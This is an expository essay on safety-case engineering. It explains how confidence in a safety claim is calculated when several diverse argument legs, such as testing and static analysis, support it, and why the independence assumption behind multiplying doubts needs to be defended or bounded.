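# Supporting one safety claim with several subcases, and the risk of assuming that they are independent

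## What it means to support one safety claim several times

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most regulations for critical systems, in fields such as nuclear power, air traffic control and defence, require something like a safety case. The argument starts from a broad claim, which is a true-or-false statement that the case sets out to support, such as "the reactor's protection system is adequately safe". It then breaks that claim down into narrower ones until each can be supported by evidence an engineer can produce, such as a test record, a proof or the findings of a review. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra distinguish deterministic arguments (such as a formal proof), probabilistic arguments (such as a failure rate estimated from tests) and qualitative arguments (such as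 compliance with a quality standard). Other things being equal, they prefer them in that order.

Engineers sometimes support the same claim more than once. They test a program and also prove something about it, or they ask two teams to analyse it separately, hoping that a mistake in one piece of work will not be repeated in the other. Each line of support, argued separately with its own evidence and assumptions, is called a subcase, or a "leg" in much of the literature. A diversity argument supports one claim with several subcases that are supposed to have different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, remarked that engineers had used such arguments for years without any formal account of how much confidence they add, and offered what they called a tentative beginning.

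A subcase's contribution can be measured by how much it increases confidence in the claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) defines confidence as the probability that a particular person, perhaps a regulator, assigns to the claim being true, and doubt as one minus that probability. Confidence differs from the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection system fails when it is called on. For example, an assessor might be 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000. The same evidence would give the assessor less confidence in a stricter claim.

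*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that its developers disabled but left in place. Such code is a hazard because a fault may make it reachable, with unpredictable consequences. The engineers run tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. Coverage falls a little short of the target, so they add static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The assessors are 95% confident in the claim based on the tests and 90% confident based on the static analysis, so their doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two subcases are independent, meaning that their failures are unrelated, the assessors can multiply these doubts to get 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby put the independence condition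 into a sideclaim, a claim that states when a step of the argument is valid.

### Four relations between subcases

Several subcases under one claim do not always make a diversity argument. Bloomfield and Rushby picture the ways a claim could be false as an area, with each subcase covering part of it. They distinguish arrangements of subcases by where the covered regions lie relative to each other.

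Testing and static analysis are diverse subcases because each addresses the whole claim and the regions they cover overlap heavily. Static analysis may catch what testing misses.

Partitioned subcases each cover a different part of the claim. Suppose a system faces two hazards, and an engineer argues one subcase for Hazard 1 alone, one for Hazard 2 alone, and one for everything else, including both at once. If these carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessors' confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, then confidence in the parent claim is the weighted average, 90.5%. A further 1% of doubt about whether the partition is complete lowers it to 89.6%. The subcases do not check one another, so even excellent work on Hazard 2 would not correct a mistake in the analysis of Hazard 1.

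One subcase is contained in another when it rules out only what the other already rules out. Re-running a selection of last month's tests, for example, would add a contained subcase. Confidence in the running example would stay at 95% if static analysis could detect only unreachable code that testing also detects. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for containment as a way of arguing, but they keep it as a cautious limiting case for assessors who cannot show that their subcases are independent.

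Cumulative subcases build on one another, and the claim needs all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from a study by Barrett and colleagues, in which the claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. Monitoring must detect a novel attack within a day, staff must then revise the safety case within five days, and they must then take the system offline within one more day. Confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, with each later figure assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the three gives about 22% confidence in the claim, which is lower than the confidence in any single step.

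Confidence in the parent claim depends heavily on how the subcases relate. Bloomfield and Rushby work through three subcases with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the subcases are diverse and independent, confidence in the parent claim is 99.7%. If they are contained, it is 90%, and if they partition the claim with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 86.5%. In a cumulative chain, where the later steps have conditional probabilities of 89% and 95%, it is 76%. These arrangements can look identical in a diagram, as one box with three boxes beneath it. Barrett and colleagues, for example, drew their cumulative chain much as one would draw a partition. An assessor therefore has to work out the relation from the subcases' content. Diverse and contained subcases are probably the hardest to tell apart, because two subcases that use different techniques may still rule out nearly the same things.

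### Diverse safeguards and diverse arguments

The intuition behind diversity arguments comes from engineering practice with machines. A protection system may have two channels, one monitoring temperature and the other pressure, and either can shut the plant down. The second channel makes the plant safer because, if the temperature channel fails, the pressure channel can still shut the plant down and prevent an accident.

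A second subcase does nothing of the sort. The software in the running example either contains unreachable code or does not, and it will fail exactly as often after the static analysis as before. Only the assessor's belief has moved. (If the analysis turns up a fault and the developers remove it, the plant does become safer, but the repair is what made it so.)

Bloomfield and Littlewood nevertheless carry the mathematics over from machines to arguments, replacing reliability with confidence. Accepting a false claim corresponds to an accident. In their scheme, an assessor rejects the claim if either subcase fails to support it, so the assessor accepts a false claim only if both subcases support it, just as a dangerous condition leads to an accident only if both channels fail to stop it. Requiring support from both subcases also means rejecting more true claims, an error that may be expensive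 and that Littlewood and Wright deliberately leave out of their analysis.

The analogy is useful but imperfect. A broken temperature sensor doesn't affect the pressure channel, but evidence from one subcase can undermine another. For example, a single test failure of a kind that a proof was supposed to rule out refutes the proof. Engineers can also, at least in principle, count how often a channel fails, but nobody has a series of identical cases in which to count how often a particular assessor's assumptions about a particular system turn out false, so those probabilities have to be subjective.

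### The ceiling on a single argument

Bloomfield and Littlewood use an example to explain why one wouldn't simply gather more of the same kind of evidence. The claim is that a protection system's software has a probability of failure on demand below one in 1,000, and the evidence is 4,603 demands without a failure. If the probability of failure were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in that many demands would be 0.999 to the power 4,603, or roughly 0.01. The evidence therefore gives 99% confidence in the claim, and the remaining doubt, *a*, is 0.01.

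All of this takes for granted that the test demands are representative of those the system will meet in service and that they are statistically independent of one another. Let *p* be the assessor's doubt about those assumptions. The doubt in the claim then has two parts, one for the case where the assumptions hold and one for the case where they do not:

doubt in the claim = *a* × (1 − *p*) + (doubt if the assumptions are false) × *p*

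Nobody knows much about the quantity in brackets. Bloomfield and Littlewood take the cautious course of supposing that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, which sets that quantity to 1 and turns the equation into a bound:

doubt in the claim ≤ *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*

If an assessor is certain of the assumptions, *p* = 0 and the doubt in the claim is at most 0.01. If the assessor is only 99% sure of them, *p* = 0.01 and the bound nearly doubles, to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199.

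More testing reduces *a* but not *p*. Suppose the engineers double the run to 9,206 demands, again without a failure. This cuts *a* from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the bound falls only from 0.0199 to about 0.0101. The bound never drops below *p*, however many demands they add, because if the test demands misrepresent real operation, more demands drawn in the same way will too.

The exact height of the ceiling depends on the cautious step. If an assessor thought the claim had an even chance of being true when the assumptions were false, and further tests revealed nothing more about that case, the assessor's doubt could not fall below half of *p*. The formula also simplifies by assuming that test results don't change *p*. Both points may move the ceiling, but neither removes it.

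If a mathematical verification shows that a program implements its formal specification, and the specification correctly captures what the engineers wanted, then the program is free of the faults in question and *a* is zero. The only remaining doubt is whether the specification does capture what they wanted, and checking the proof again will not help with that. Testing the program against the engineers' actual requirements might, because a program that faithfully implements a wrong specification can fail such a test. For two proofs of the same claim, Bloomfield and Littlewood show that the doubt is at most the probability that the assumptions of both are false. The second proof therefore helps only to the extent that this probability is smaller than each assumption's own probability of being false.

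In the running example, the testing subcase assumes, among other things, that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code rather than on the source code it was compiled from. If they measured it on the source code, repeating the measurement would not help. Static analysis could help, provided that it examines the executable code. If it also works from the source code, the two subcases share an assumption, and both would miss unreachable code that the compiler introduced.

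### Four ways of building two subcases

Bloomfield and Littlewood found four patterns in use, and these protect against rather different mistakes.

A safety case can combine a logical proof with statistical testing, as the British defence standard 00-55 suggested. The two subcases support different statements. A proof aims to show that the system is completely free of some class of faults, while tests only give a bound on how often it fails. If the safety case needs a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000, the tests address that directly, and the proof adds to the confidence they give.

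Another approach combines evidence of the quality of the development process with direct evaluation of the finished product. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used this approach, and the British nuclear industry still does. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, explains that the regulator expects a "multi-legged approach". This combines a demonstration of excellence at every stage of production with confidence-building measures, which independent people carry out using different techniques from those used in production.

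A simple subcase may also be used to back up a complex one. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a British civil aviation standard for air traffic software, under which the main subcase may contain extensive evidence and the simple one is there only to compensate for potentially serious weaknesses in the main one. Similarly, some protection systems back up a complex software channel with a simple hard-wired one.

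Lastly, separate teams may analyse the same evidence without communicating. Littlewood and Wright find this plausible where hard evidence is scarce and the argument relies mostly on expert judgement, because different people may not make the same mistakes. It doesn't protect against errors in the evidence itself, since all the teams use it.

Bloomfield and Littlewood concluded that there was no agreement on the best structure. They suggest that symmetrical subcases may suit an engineer who knows little about how the arguments could fail, whereas designing one subcase to compensate for another requires knowing the other's weaknesses. The number of subcases is also partly a matter of choice. In their example combining process quality with direct evaluation, Bloomfield and Littlewood put static analysis and testing in a single subcase, while Bloomfield and Rushby give each technique its own.

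### Whether "and" or "or" joins diverse subcases

If one of two diverse subcases fails, the usual safety case diagrams do not show whether the claim still holds. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), such notations express the structure of the reasoning but generally lack rules for deriving confidence from it.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, join diverse subcases by "or". Their example is the claim that a system is fit for use, with conclusive tests on one side and formal verification on the other. They class these as "alternative" arguments, because an assessor with no confidence in the tests can still draw some from the verification. They contrast them with "complementary" arguments, such as a list of hazards that engineers must all deal with. For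 alternative arguments they use a "noisy or", a logical "or" in which each subcase supports the claim with a certain strength. If T and A are the confidence in testing and in static analysis, and *s* and *t* the strengths of their links to the claim, then

confidence in the claim = *s*T + *t*A − *st*TA

With both links at full strength, the running example gives 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855, or 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby object to the reasoning behind this, which they paraphrase as "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other." In their view, each subcase removes some concerns about the claim, and an assessor should accept the claim only after finding both subcases sound, so the logic is "and". When they measure confidence, however, they add up the concerns that at least one subcase has removed, as one would for "or", and for independent subcases they get the same 99.5%.

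Their earlier method avoided this apparent inconsistency by applying the "and" to the arithmetic too, multiplying the two confidences. In the running example that gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so adding a sound static analysis to the tests would have lowered confidence by almost ten points. They no longer recommend the method for general use.

The disagreement is more about procedure than about the number. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the static analyser ran on an outdated version of the program, and confidence in that subcase falls to zero. Under "or", the formula gives 95% and the claim remains supported. Under "and", the case is unsound, and the engineers cannot calculate confidence in the claim until they either repair the subcase or withdraw it and argue from testing alone. If they withdraw it, somebody has to decide openly whether 95% is enough.

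Requiring both subcases to hold ("and") seems a better rule for accepting a claim than requiring only one ("or"), although "or" explains why anyone commissions a second subcase. If one subcase collapses, that is also evidence about the other. For example, someone who ran the analyser on an old version of the software may have used the same version on the test rig. The "or" formula doesn't account for this if the assessor changes only the number for the collapsed subcase. The "and" rule also matches practice in at least one industry. Littlewood and Wright report that the British nuclear sector would not accept a failure during testing, whatever could be inferred statistically from the rest of the run.

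## Multiplying the doubts, with independence as a claim to be defended

Bloomfield and Rushby reach 99.5% in the running example by counting concerns. They define a concern as a specific scenario in which the claim is false, such as one where a disabled debugging routine is still in the program. The assessor gives each scenario a subjective probability, and each subcase rules out some of the scenarios. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which uses the same method of building safety cases, says a second subcase helps because combining alternative arguments reduces the set of assumptions on which confidence depends.

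### From two overlapping regions to a product

Picture all the concerns as a rectangle with an area of 1. Testing covers 0.95 of it and static analysis covers 0.90. These add up to 1.85, more than the whole rectangle, because the sum counts twice every concern that both subcases remove. Subtracting the overlap once corrects this. If T and A are the confidence from testing and from static analysis, then

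confidence in the claim = T + A − (overlap of T and A)

This much is true however the subcases are related. The difficulty is that T and A don't tell us how large the overlap is, and this is where independence comes in. If the subcases are independent, static analysis removes the same share of the concerns that testing covers as it does of the whole rectangle, namely 90%. The overlap is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and confidence in the claim is 1.85 − 0.855 = 0.995. Since T + A − TA equals 1 − (1 − T)(1 − A), the same result can be written more simply:

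doubt in the claim = doubt from testing × doubt from static analysis

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts.

The formula is easier to judge by looking only at the 5% of concerns that testing leaves open, because how well static analysis does on the other 95% doesn't affect the result. Independence means that static analysis removes 90% of that 5%, just as it removes 90% of all concerns, which leaves 0.5%. If it removed only half of the 5%, the doubt would be 2.5%, five times as much.

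Static analysis may do worse on the code that testing failed to settle than it does on code in general. Suppose the program appears able to reach a leftover routine through a jump whose target is computed at run time. The analyser may have to assume that the routine is reachable, and the testers may attribute the gap in their coverage to a rare condition that they never triggered. Both techniques would then fail on the same routine.

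The formula extends to any number of subcases, and the result depends more on the independence assumption with each one added. Ten independent subcases that each gave 50% confidence would together give 99.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby rule out such weak subcases by requiring assessors to judge every subclaim true before they calculate anything, and nobody would judge a claim true with only 50% confidence in it.

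They also warn that the formula becomes less accurate when independence fails, particularly if confidence in each subcase is low. For two subcases at 49%, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they have none in common. In the running example, with subcases at 95% and 90%, confidence could not be lower than 95%, but the doubt could be further out in relative terms. The formula gives a doubt of 0.5% when the truth might be 5%, a factor of ten, compared with 26% when the truth might be 51%, a factor of two, in the 49% example. An assessor deciding whether a reactor may start up probably cares more about the factor of ten.

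Multiplying the doubts also requires all the confidence to come from the subcases, because the rectangle starts as all doubt. But an assessor who knows the developers may already be 80% confident that they left no unreachable code, and the figures of 95% and 90% may both include that earlier opinion. Multiplying the doubts would then count it twice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, avoids this. The assessor starts at odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone would raise them to 19 to 1, a factor of 4.75, and static analysis alone would raise them to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the odds after both are 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1. This is 97.7% confidence, compared with the 99.5% obtained by multiplying the doubts.

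### If the sideclaim is false

The sideclaim in the running example is that the subcases are adequately diverse and independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers to support it with its own subcase. This is perhaps the best thing about their method, since the most important assumption in the calculation might otherwise never appear in the safety case.

The assessors then give the sideclaim a number, as they would any other claim. In the example they are 90% confident in it, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again to get 0.90 × 0.995, or about 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gave on its own, so on these figures the assessors would do better to leave out the static analysis.

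The drop comes from what the multiplication leaves out. In Bloomfield and Rushby's logic, the subclaims establish the claim provided that the sideclaim holds, and the argument offers nothing for the case where it doesn't. A full calculation would cover both cases:

confidence in the claim = (confidence if the sideclaim is true) × P(sideclaim true) + (confidence if it is false) × P(sideclaim false)

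Multiplying by 90% keeps the first term and sets the second to zero, so confidence in the claim is at least 89.5%. Bloomfield and Littlewood took the same cautious step when they supposed that a claim is false whenever its assumptions are false.

For some sideclaims, zero is not far off. If the engineers argue hazard by hazard and the sideclaim states that their list of hazards is complete, a missing hazard could make the system unsafe however well they dealt with the others. Losing independence is less drastic. If testing and static analysis turn out to have the same blind spots, the tests still ran and the coverage is still what it was. The assessors lose the extra confidence that came from combining the two, but they can fall back on testing alone:

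0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905, or about 99.1%

Bloomfield and Rushby do not give this calculation, but they recommend one of the same form for overall risk, which weighs the risk if the safety case is correct against the risk if it is not. The calculation here holds only if each subcase supports the whole claim and the 95% from testing would still stand if the subcases were found to be dependent. It also assumes that static analysis would then add nothing to testing, which is cautious, since dependent subcases can still catch some different problems.

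The second of those conditions is the one most likely to fail. If the subcases are dependent because both teams worked from an outdated version of the program, the test results are worth much less than 95% as well. The overall figure depends on how much confidence remains in such a case:

| What a false sideclaim means | Confidence that remains | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All support is lost, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation | 0% | 89.5% |
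| A shared mistake leaves the claim at even odds | 50% | 94.5% |
| Static analysis adds nothing, but testing stands | 95% | 99.1% |

The overall figure falls below 95% whenever the remaining confidence is less than about 54%. Even then, the static analysis would have done no harm, because a shared mistake that spoils the tests would have spoiled them without it. The 95% for testing alone should already have allowed for that mistake.

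It would help to split the sideclaim in two, because "adequately diverse and independent" covers failures with very different consequences. Suppose the assessors are 98% confident that each subcase really addresses the whole claim and, if so, 92% confident that the two are independent. Their confidence in both parts together is about the same 90%. If they give the claim no support when the first part fails, and fall back on testing when only the second fails, their confidence in the claim is 0.98 × (0.92 × 0.995 + 0.08 × 0.95), or about 97.2%.

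### Dempster's rule and independent witnesses

Several rival methods for calculating confidence in safety cases use Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and belief committed to neither. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, uses two witnesses to explain the theory's rule for combining evidence. Betty tells him that a tree limb has fallen on his car, and he thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she is reliable. If she is reliable, the limb fell. If she isn't, it may have fallen anyway, so the remaining 0.1 counts neither for nor against the claim. Sally, whom he trusts equally, independently tells him the same thing. The probability that neither is reliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so his degree of belief that the limb fell is 0.99.

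This is the product of doubts again, and it is much older than safety cases. In *The combination of evidence*, Shafer (1986) credits the simplest version to George Hooper in the 1680s.

The general rule also deals with witnesses who disagree. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson, 2013) sets out the procedure. One lists every combination of states the sources could be in, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, discards the combinations that contradict themselves, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. The multiplication requires independence, as it does in Bloomfield and Rushby's method. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) describes statistical independence of the sources as the only essential restriction that current versions of the theory place on the rule. An engineer who switches to Dempster-Shafer theory therefore still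 has to defend the claim of independence.

Shafer gives an example where the rule can't be applied directly. Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar, but both might have mistaken a dog for one. He handles this by adding the dog to the calculation as a separate question with its own evidence. That leaves three independent items: the evidence about the dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's. In the running example, the outdated version of the program would correspond to the dog.

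This works only for a shared uncertainty that somebody has thought of. Wilson reports a common complaint that it can be hard to know when pieces of evidence are independent, or even what "independent" means here. Shafer's answer was to compare each piece of evidence to a message encoded with a randomly chosen code, and to call two pieces independent if they compare well to messages whose codes were chosen separately. Wilson replies that this may be very hard to judge in practice, especially if the comparison is vague.

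*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule. It argues that two pieces of evidence about the same thing can't be independent, because both depend on what is actually the case. In its example, two sources agree about a coin's bias, and the rule gives a much stronger bias than either source suggested. If both put the chance of heads at 90% and tails at 10%, for instance, the rule gives heads a chance of 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%.

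The objection has less force against the two witnesses, because Shafer assumes that their reliability is independent, not that their statements are. But it is a good objection to multiplying two opinions about the same evidence. If two teams read the same test record and each is 90% confident in the claim, the second team has mostly confirmed that the first read the record properly, rather than supplied a second reason to believe the claim.

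The result also depends on how one treats the leftover doubt. If two subcases each give 49% belief in a claim and commit the other 51% to neither side, Dempster's rule gives 74% belief, the same as multiplying the doubts. If the 51% counts as belief that the claim is false, the rule gives 48%. This may be one reason methods that look alike disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Ayoub and colleagues, who use a standard Dempster-Shafer rule for diverse subcases, get results very different from Bloomfield and Rushby's own.

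Another reason Bloomfield and Rushby avoid these methods is that they let positive and negative evidence offset each other. Suppose testing, with a reliability of 95%, supports the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, but the static analyser, with a reliability of 90%, reports an unreachable block. Dempster's rule gives 66% belief that the claim is true, 31% that it is false, and 3% committed to neither. An engineer would do better to look at the block. Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure requires people to settle such conflicts before they calculate confidence, which is clearly right in this example.

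### Adding up evidence instead

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, by Herd and colleagues, gives the assessor different operations for independent and dependent evidence. It uses subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1, together with a starting probability for use when evidence is lacking. One can build an opinion by counting evidence. With *r* favourable items, no unfavourable ones and the usual settings,

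belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + 2) and uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + 2)

On this scale, 38 favourable items give 95% belief and 18 give 90%, so these can represent testing and static analysis respectively in the running example.

For independent sources, Herd and colleagues use "cumulative fusion", which amounts to adding the items together. For dependent sources, they use "averaging fusion", which amounts to taking the mean. They don't apply either method to testing and static analysis, but if they did, adding would give 56 items and a belief of 56 ÷ 58, or 96.6%. Averaging would give 28 items and a belief of 28 ÷ 30, or 93.3%.

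Both figures are surprisingly low. Cumulative fusion assumes independence, as the product of doubts does, yet it leaves 3.4% uncertain where the product leaves a doubt of 0.5%. This is because cumulative fusion counts the static analysis as 18 more observations of the same kind as the first 38, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a second filter that catches nine-tenths of whatever got through the first. Justifying 99.5% therefore requires treating the subcases as filters as well as assuming independence. The filter assumption is more suitable for a static analyser than for a second batch of tests.

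Averaging, like multiplying by the sideclaim, wrongly takes the assessor below the 95% from testing alone. It makes sense when two teams disagree about one test record, since the truth plausibly lies between their opinions, but much less sense when a sound static analysis overlaps with the tests, because the overlap is no reason to trust the tests less.

Definitions of independence also differ. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the bodies of evidence behind them don't overlap, and they distinguish this from statistical independence. A test record and an analyser's report would normally meet this definition, because they are different documents from different tools. But separate evidence is not enough to justify multiplying the doubts, because the two might share an assumption, for example that the compiler introduced no code of its own, and could then both be wrong together.

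The paper's worked example doesn't test any of this. It fuses two supports for the claim that engineers have mitigated a hazard, but one has no evidence and is wholly uncertain, so fusion leaves the other unchanged. In the most favourable scenario, belief in the other support is 95%. Belief in the parent claim is lower, at 91%, only because the authors allow for some uncertainty in the inference from that support to the claim.

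Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent in practice, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or the same AI model. Their method requires the assessor to treat two sources as either independent or dependent, and has no intermediate option for subcases that share one assumption but differ in everything else. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work, and suggest that it might represent the shared sources of information explicitly.

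## Bounding confidence without assuming independence

Engineers who cannot show that their subcases are independent can still claim the confidence that holds however the subcases depend on each other. In the running example, that is 95%, the confidence from testing alone.

### The Fréchet bounds

The joint doubt is the share of concerns that neither subcase removes. It is at most 5%, because testing leaves only 5% of concerns open and anything both techniques miss must be among them. It could be zero if static analysis removed every concern that testing missed. Confidence in the claim therefore lies between 95% and 100%, and only 95% is safe to assume.

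These limits are a case of the Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. The probability that two things both happen is at most the probability of the less likely one. It is at least the amount by which their probabilities add up to more than 1, or zero if they do not. For subcases with doubts *d*₁ and *d*₂,

max(0, *d*₁ + *d*₂ − 1) ≤ joint doubt ≤ min(*d*₁, *d*₂)

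*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reports that Fréchet also proved that nobody can narrow this range without information about the dependence, because each limit occurs under some possible dependence. The bounds extend to any number of subcases, but with ten of them, they still guarantee only that the joint doubt is no larger than the smallest of the ten doubts.

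An assessor who can rule out negative dependence gets a narrower range. In the running example, negative dependence would mean that static analysis does better than usual on the concerns that testing missed. If the assessor rules this out, Ferson and colleagues' formulas put the joint doubt between 0.5% and 5%. The lower figure is the product of the doubts, so the product is the best case, although assessors tend to use it as a central estimate.

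The bound requires a weaker sideclaim than the product does. The engineers don't have to argue that the subcases are independent, only that each addresses the whole claim. But the bound takes the 95% and the 90% as given. If the static analysis reveals a reason to distrust the tests, the assessors have to revise the 95%.

### How quickly correlation uses up the gain

Between the two limits, a single number can describe how two subcases depend on each other. Score a subcase 1 for a concern that it misses and 0 for one that it removes, and let *r* be the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. Then

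joint doubt = *d*₁*d*₂ + *r* × √(*d*₁(1 − *d*₁) × *d*₂(1 − *d*₂))

The first term is the product of the doubts, and the second is what dependence adds to it. With doubts of 5% and 10%, the square root is about 0.065, so every 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.1 the joint doubt rises from 0.5% to about 1.2%, and at 0.3 it reaches about 2.5%. At 0.3, static analysis misses about half of what testing misses, so adding it cuts the doubt only to about half, instead of to a tenth as it would if the two were independent.

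Stronger subcases are more sensitive to correlation. If two subcases each leave 1% doubt, their joint doubt is 0.01% if they are independent, but 0.11%, eleven times as much, if they have a correlation of 0.1. If each leaves 0.1% doubt, the same correlation makes the joint doubt about a hundred times the independent figure. For two equally good subcases with a correlation of 0.1, the joint doubt is always more than a tenth of the doubt left by either one alone. An assessor who hopes to reach very high confidence by combining two excellent subcases therefore needs much better evidence of independence than one who combines two mediocre ones.

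The correlation cannot take every value up to 1. In the running example it can be no higher than about 0.69, at which point the joint doubt is 5% and static analysis has added nothing. Entering 0.9 would give a joint doubt of 6.4%, which is impossible because it exceeds the doubt left by testing alone. The joint doubt also depends on which measure of correlation the expert has in mind. Ferson and colleagues describe another measure, the Frank model, which does run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.2 gives a joint doubt of about 1.8% by the formula above but only about 0.6% in the Frank model. It is probably safer to ask the expert what share of testing's misses the static analyser would also miss.

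### The floor under a shared assumption

Correlation measures dependence without explaining it. Often the explanation is an assumption that both subcases need. Suppose that the testers and the analysts both work from the source code, and that there is a 2% chance that the compiler introduced unreachable code of its own. If it did, both subcases fail. This accounts for 2 points of the 5% doubt from testing and 2 points of the 10% from static analysis. If the subcases are otherwise independent and *s* is the doubt about the shared assumption,

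joint doubt = *s* + (*d*₁ − *s*)(*d*₂ − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

This gives a joint doubt of 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the compiler. A correlation of about 0.27 would give the same joint doubt, so a fairly small shared doubt can account for a correlation that looks substantial.

Suppose the engineers add a third subcase, a manual review with 10% doubt, and the reviewers also read the source code. The joint doubt falls only to about 2.0%, whereas three fully independent subcases would leave 0.05%. Further reviews of the source code could not bring it below 2%. If the reviewers instead inspected the executable program, without relying on the compiler, the joint doubt would be about 0.2%. This is a tenth of the doubt left by the source code review, even though each review has 10% doubt on its own.

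Reliability engineers deal with the same problem in machines, where redundant components can fail together because of a common cause, such as vibration, contamination or faulty maintenance. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains the widely used beta-factor model, in which an engineer attributes a fraction β of a component's failure rate to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to independent failures.

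Suppose two identical sensors each fail on 1% of demands, and β is 10%. Common causes then disable both sensors on 0.1% of demands, and independent failures coincide on about 0.008%. The pair therefore fails on about 0.11% of demands, compared with 0.01% if all failures were independent. In the running example, each subcase has its own β, because the compiler accounts for 40% of the doubt from testing and 20% of the doubt from static analysis.

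Engineers have better ways of estimating β for sensors than for arguments. For sensors, they can consult records of past failures, and under the functional safety standard IEC 61508 they estimate β from a checklist about design, implementation and operation. Nobody has such records for safety arguments, and experiments on separately written programs measure program failures, which differ somewhat from failures of arguments. The correlations and the 2% used here illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

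### Seven formulas for the same three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby tabulate seven ways to combine three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. The results run from 55% to 99.7%.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with any dependence | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
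| All must hold, each building on the last | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal part of the claim | Take the mean | 85% |
| Each covers a part, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted mean | 86.5% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and they are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

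The spread from 55% to 100% comes mostly from differences in how the subclaims support the main claim, rather than from uncertainty about their dependence. If all three subclaims must hold, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 55% to 80%. If each supports the whole claim on its own, the bounds allow 90% to 100%.

The 55% figure applies only where every subclaim must be true. The doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%, and in the worst case they never coincide, so each defeats the parent claim in different circumstances and together they reduce confidence by 45 percentage points. For diverse subcases, the worst case is that the doubts coincide as far as they can, which leaves the best subcase to support the claim alone. In the running example, that is the 95% confidence from testing. Adding the doubts would reduce confidence to 85%, but that calculation doesn't apply to a diversity argument, because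 the claim can still be true when one technique fails to rule a problem out.

A worst-case bound can also be too weak to be useful. When Bloomfield and Rushby add the doubts for the AI incident response described by Barrett and colleagues, they get a confidence of zero, although the exact figure is 22%.

### Whether the second subcase earns any credit

An obvious objection to the safe bound is that it gives the second subcase no credit. In the running example, the bound is 95% whether the static analysis is at 90%, at 60%, or absent. Improving the analysis from 90% to 94% would not change the bound, but improving the tests by one point would. A manager who used the bound to guide spending would cancel the static analysis and pay for more tests, even though more tests would not reduce the doubt about the assumptions behind them.

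This is a good objection to using the bound as an estimate or to decide what work to commission, but a weaker one to using it as a statement of what the engineers have shown. If they have no argument that static analysis catches anything that testing misses, it is hard to see why the regulator should give them credit for the static analysis.

For assessors who do not know how their subcases are related, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises, which means trying out several kinds of dependence and looking further into the matter if the differences prove significant. For the running example, such an exercise might look like this:

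| Assumed dependence | Share of testing's misses that static analysis also misses | Joint doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in common | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 10% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 23% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 2 points of shared doubt | 45% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 49% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| All of testing's misses in common | 100% | 5% | 95% |

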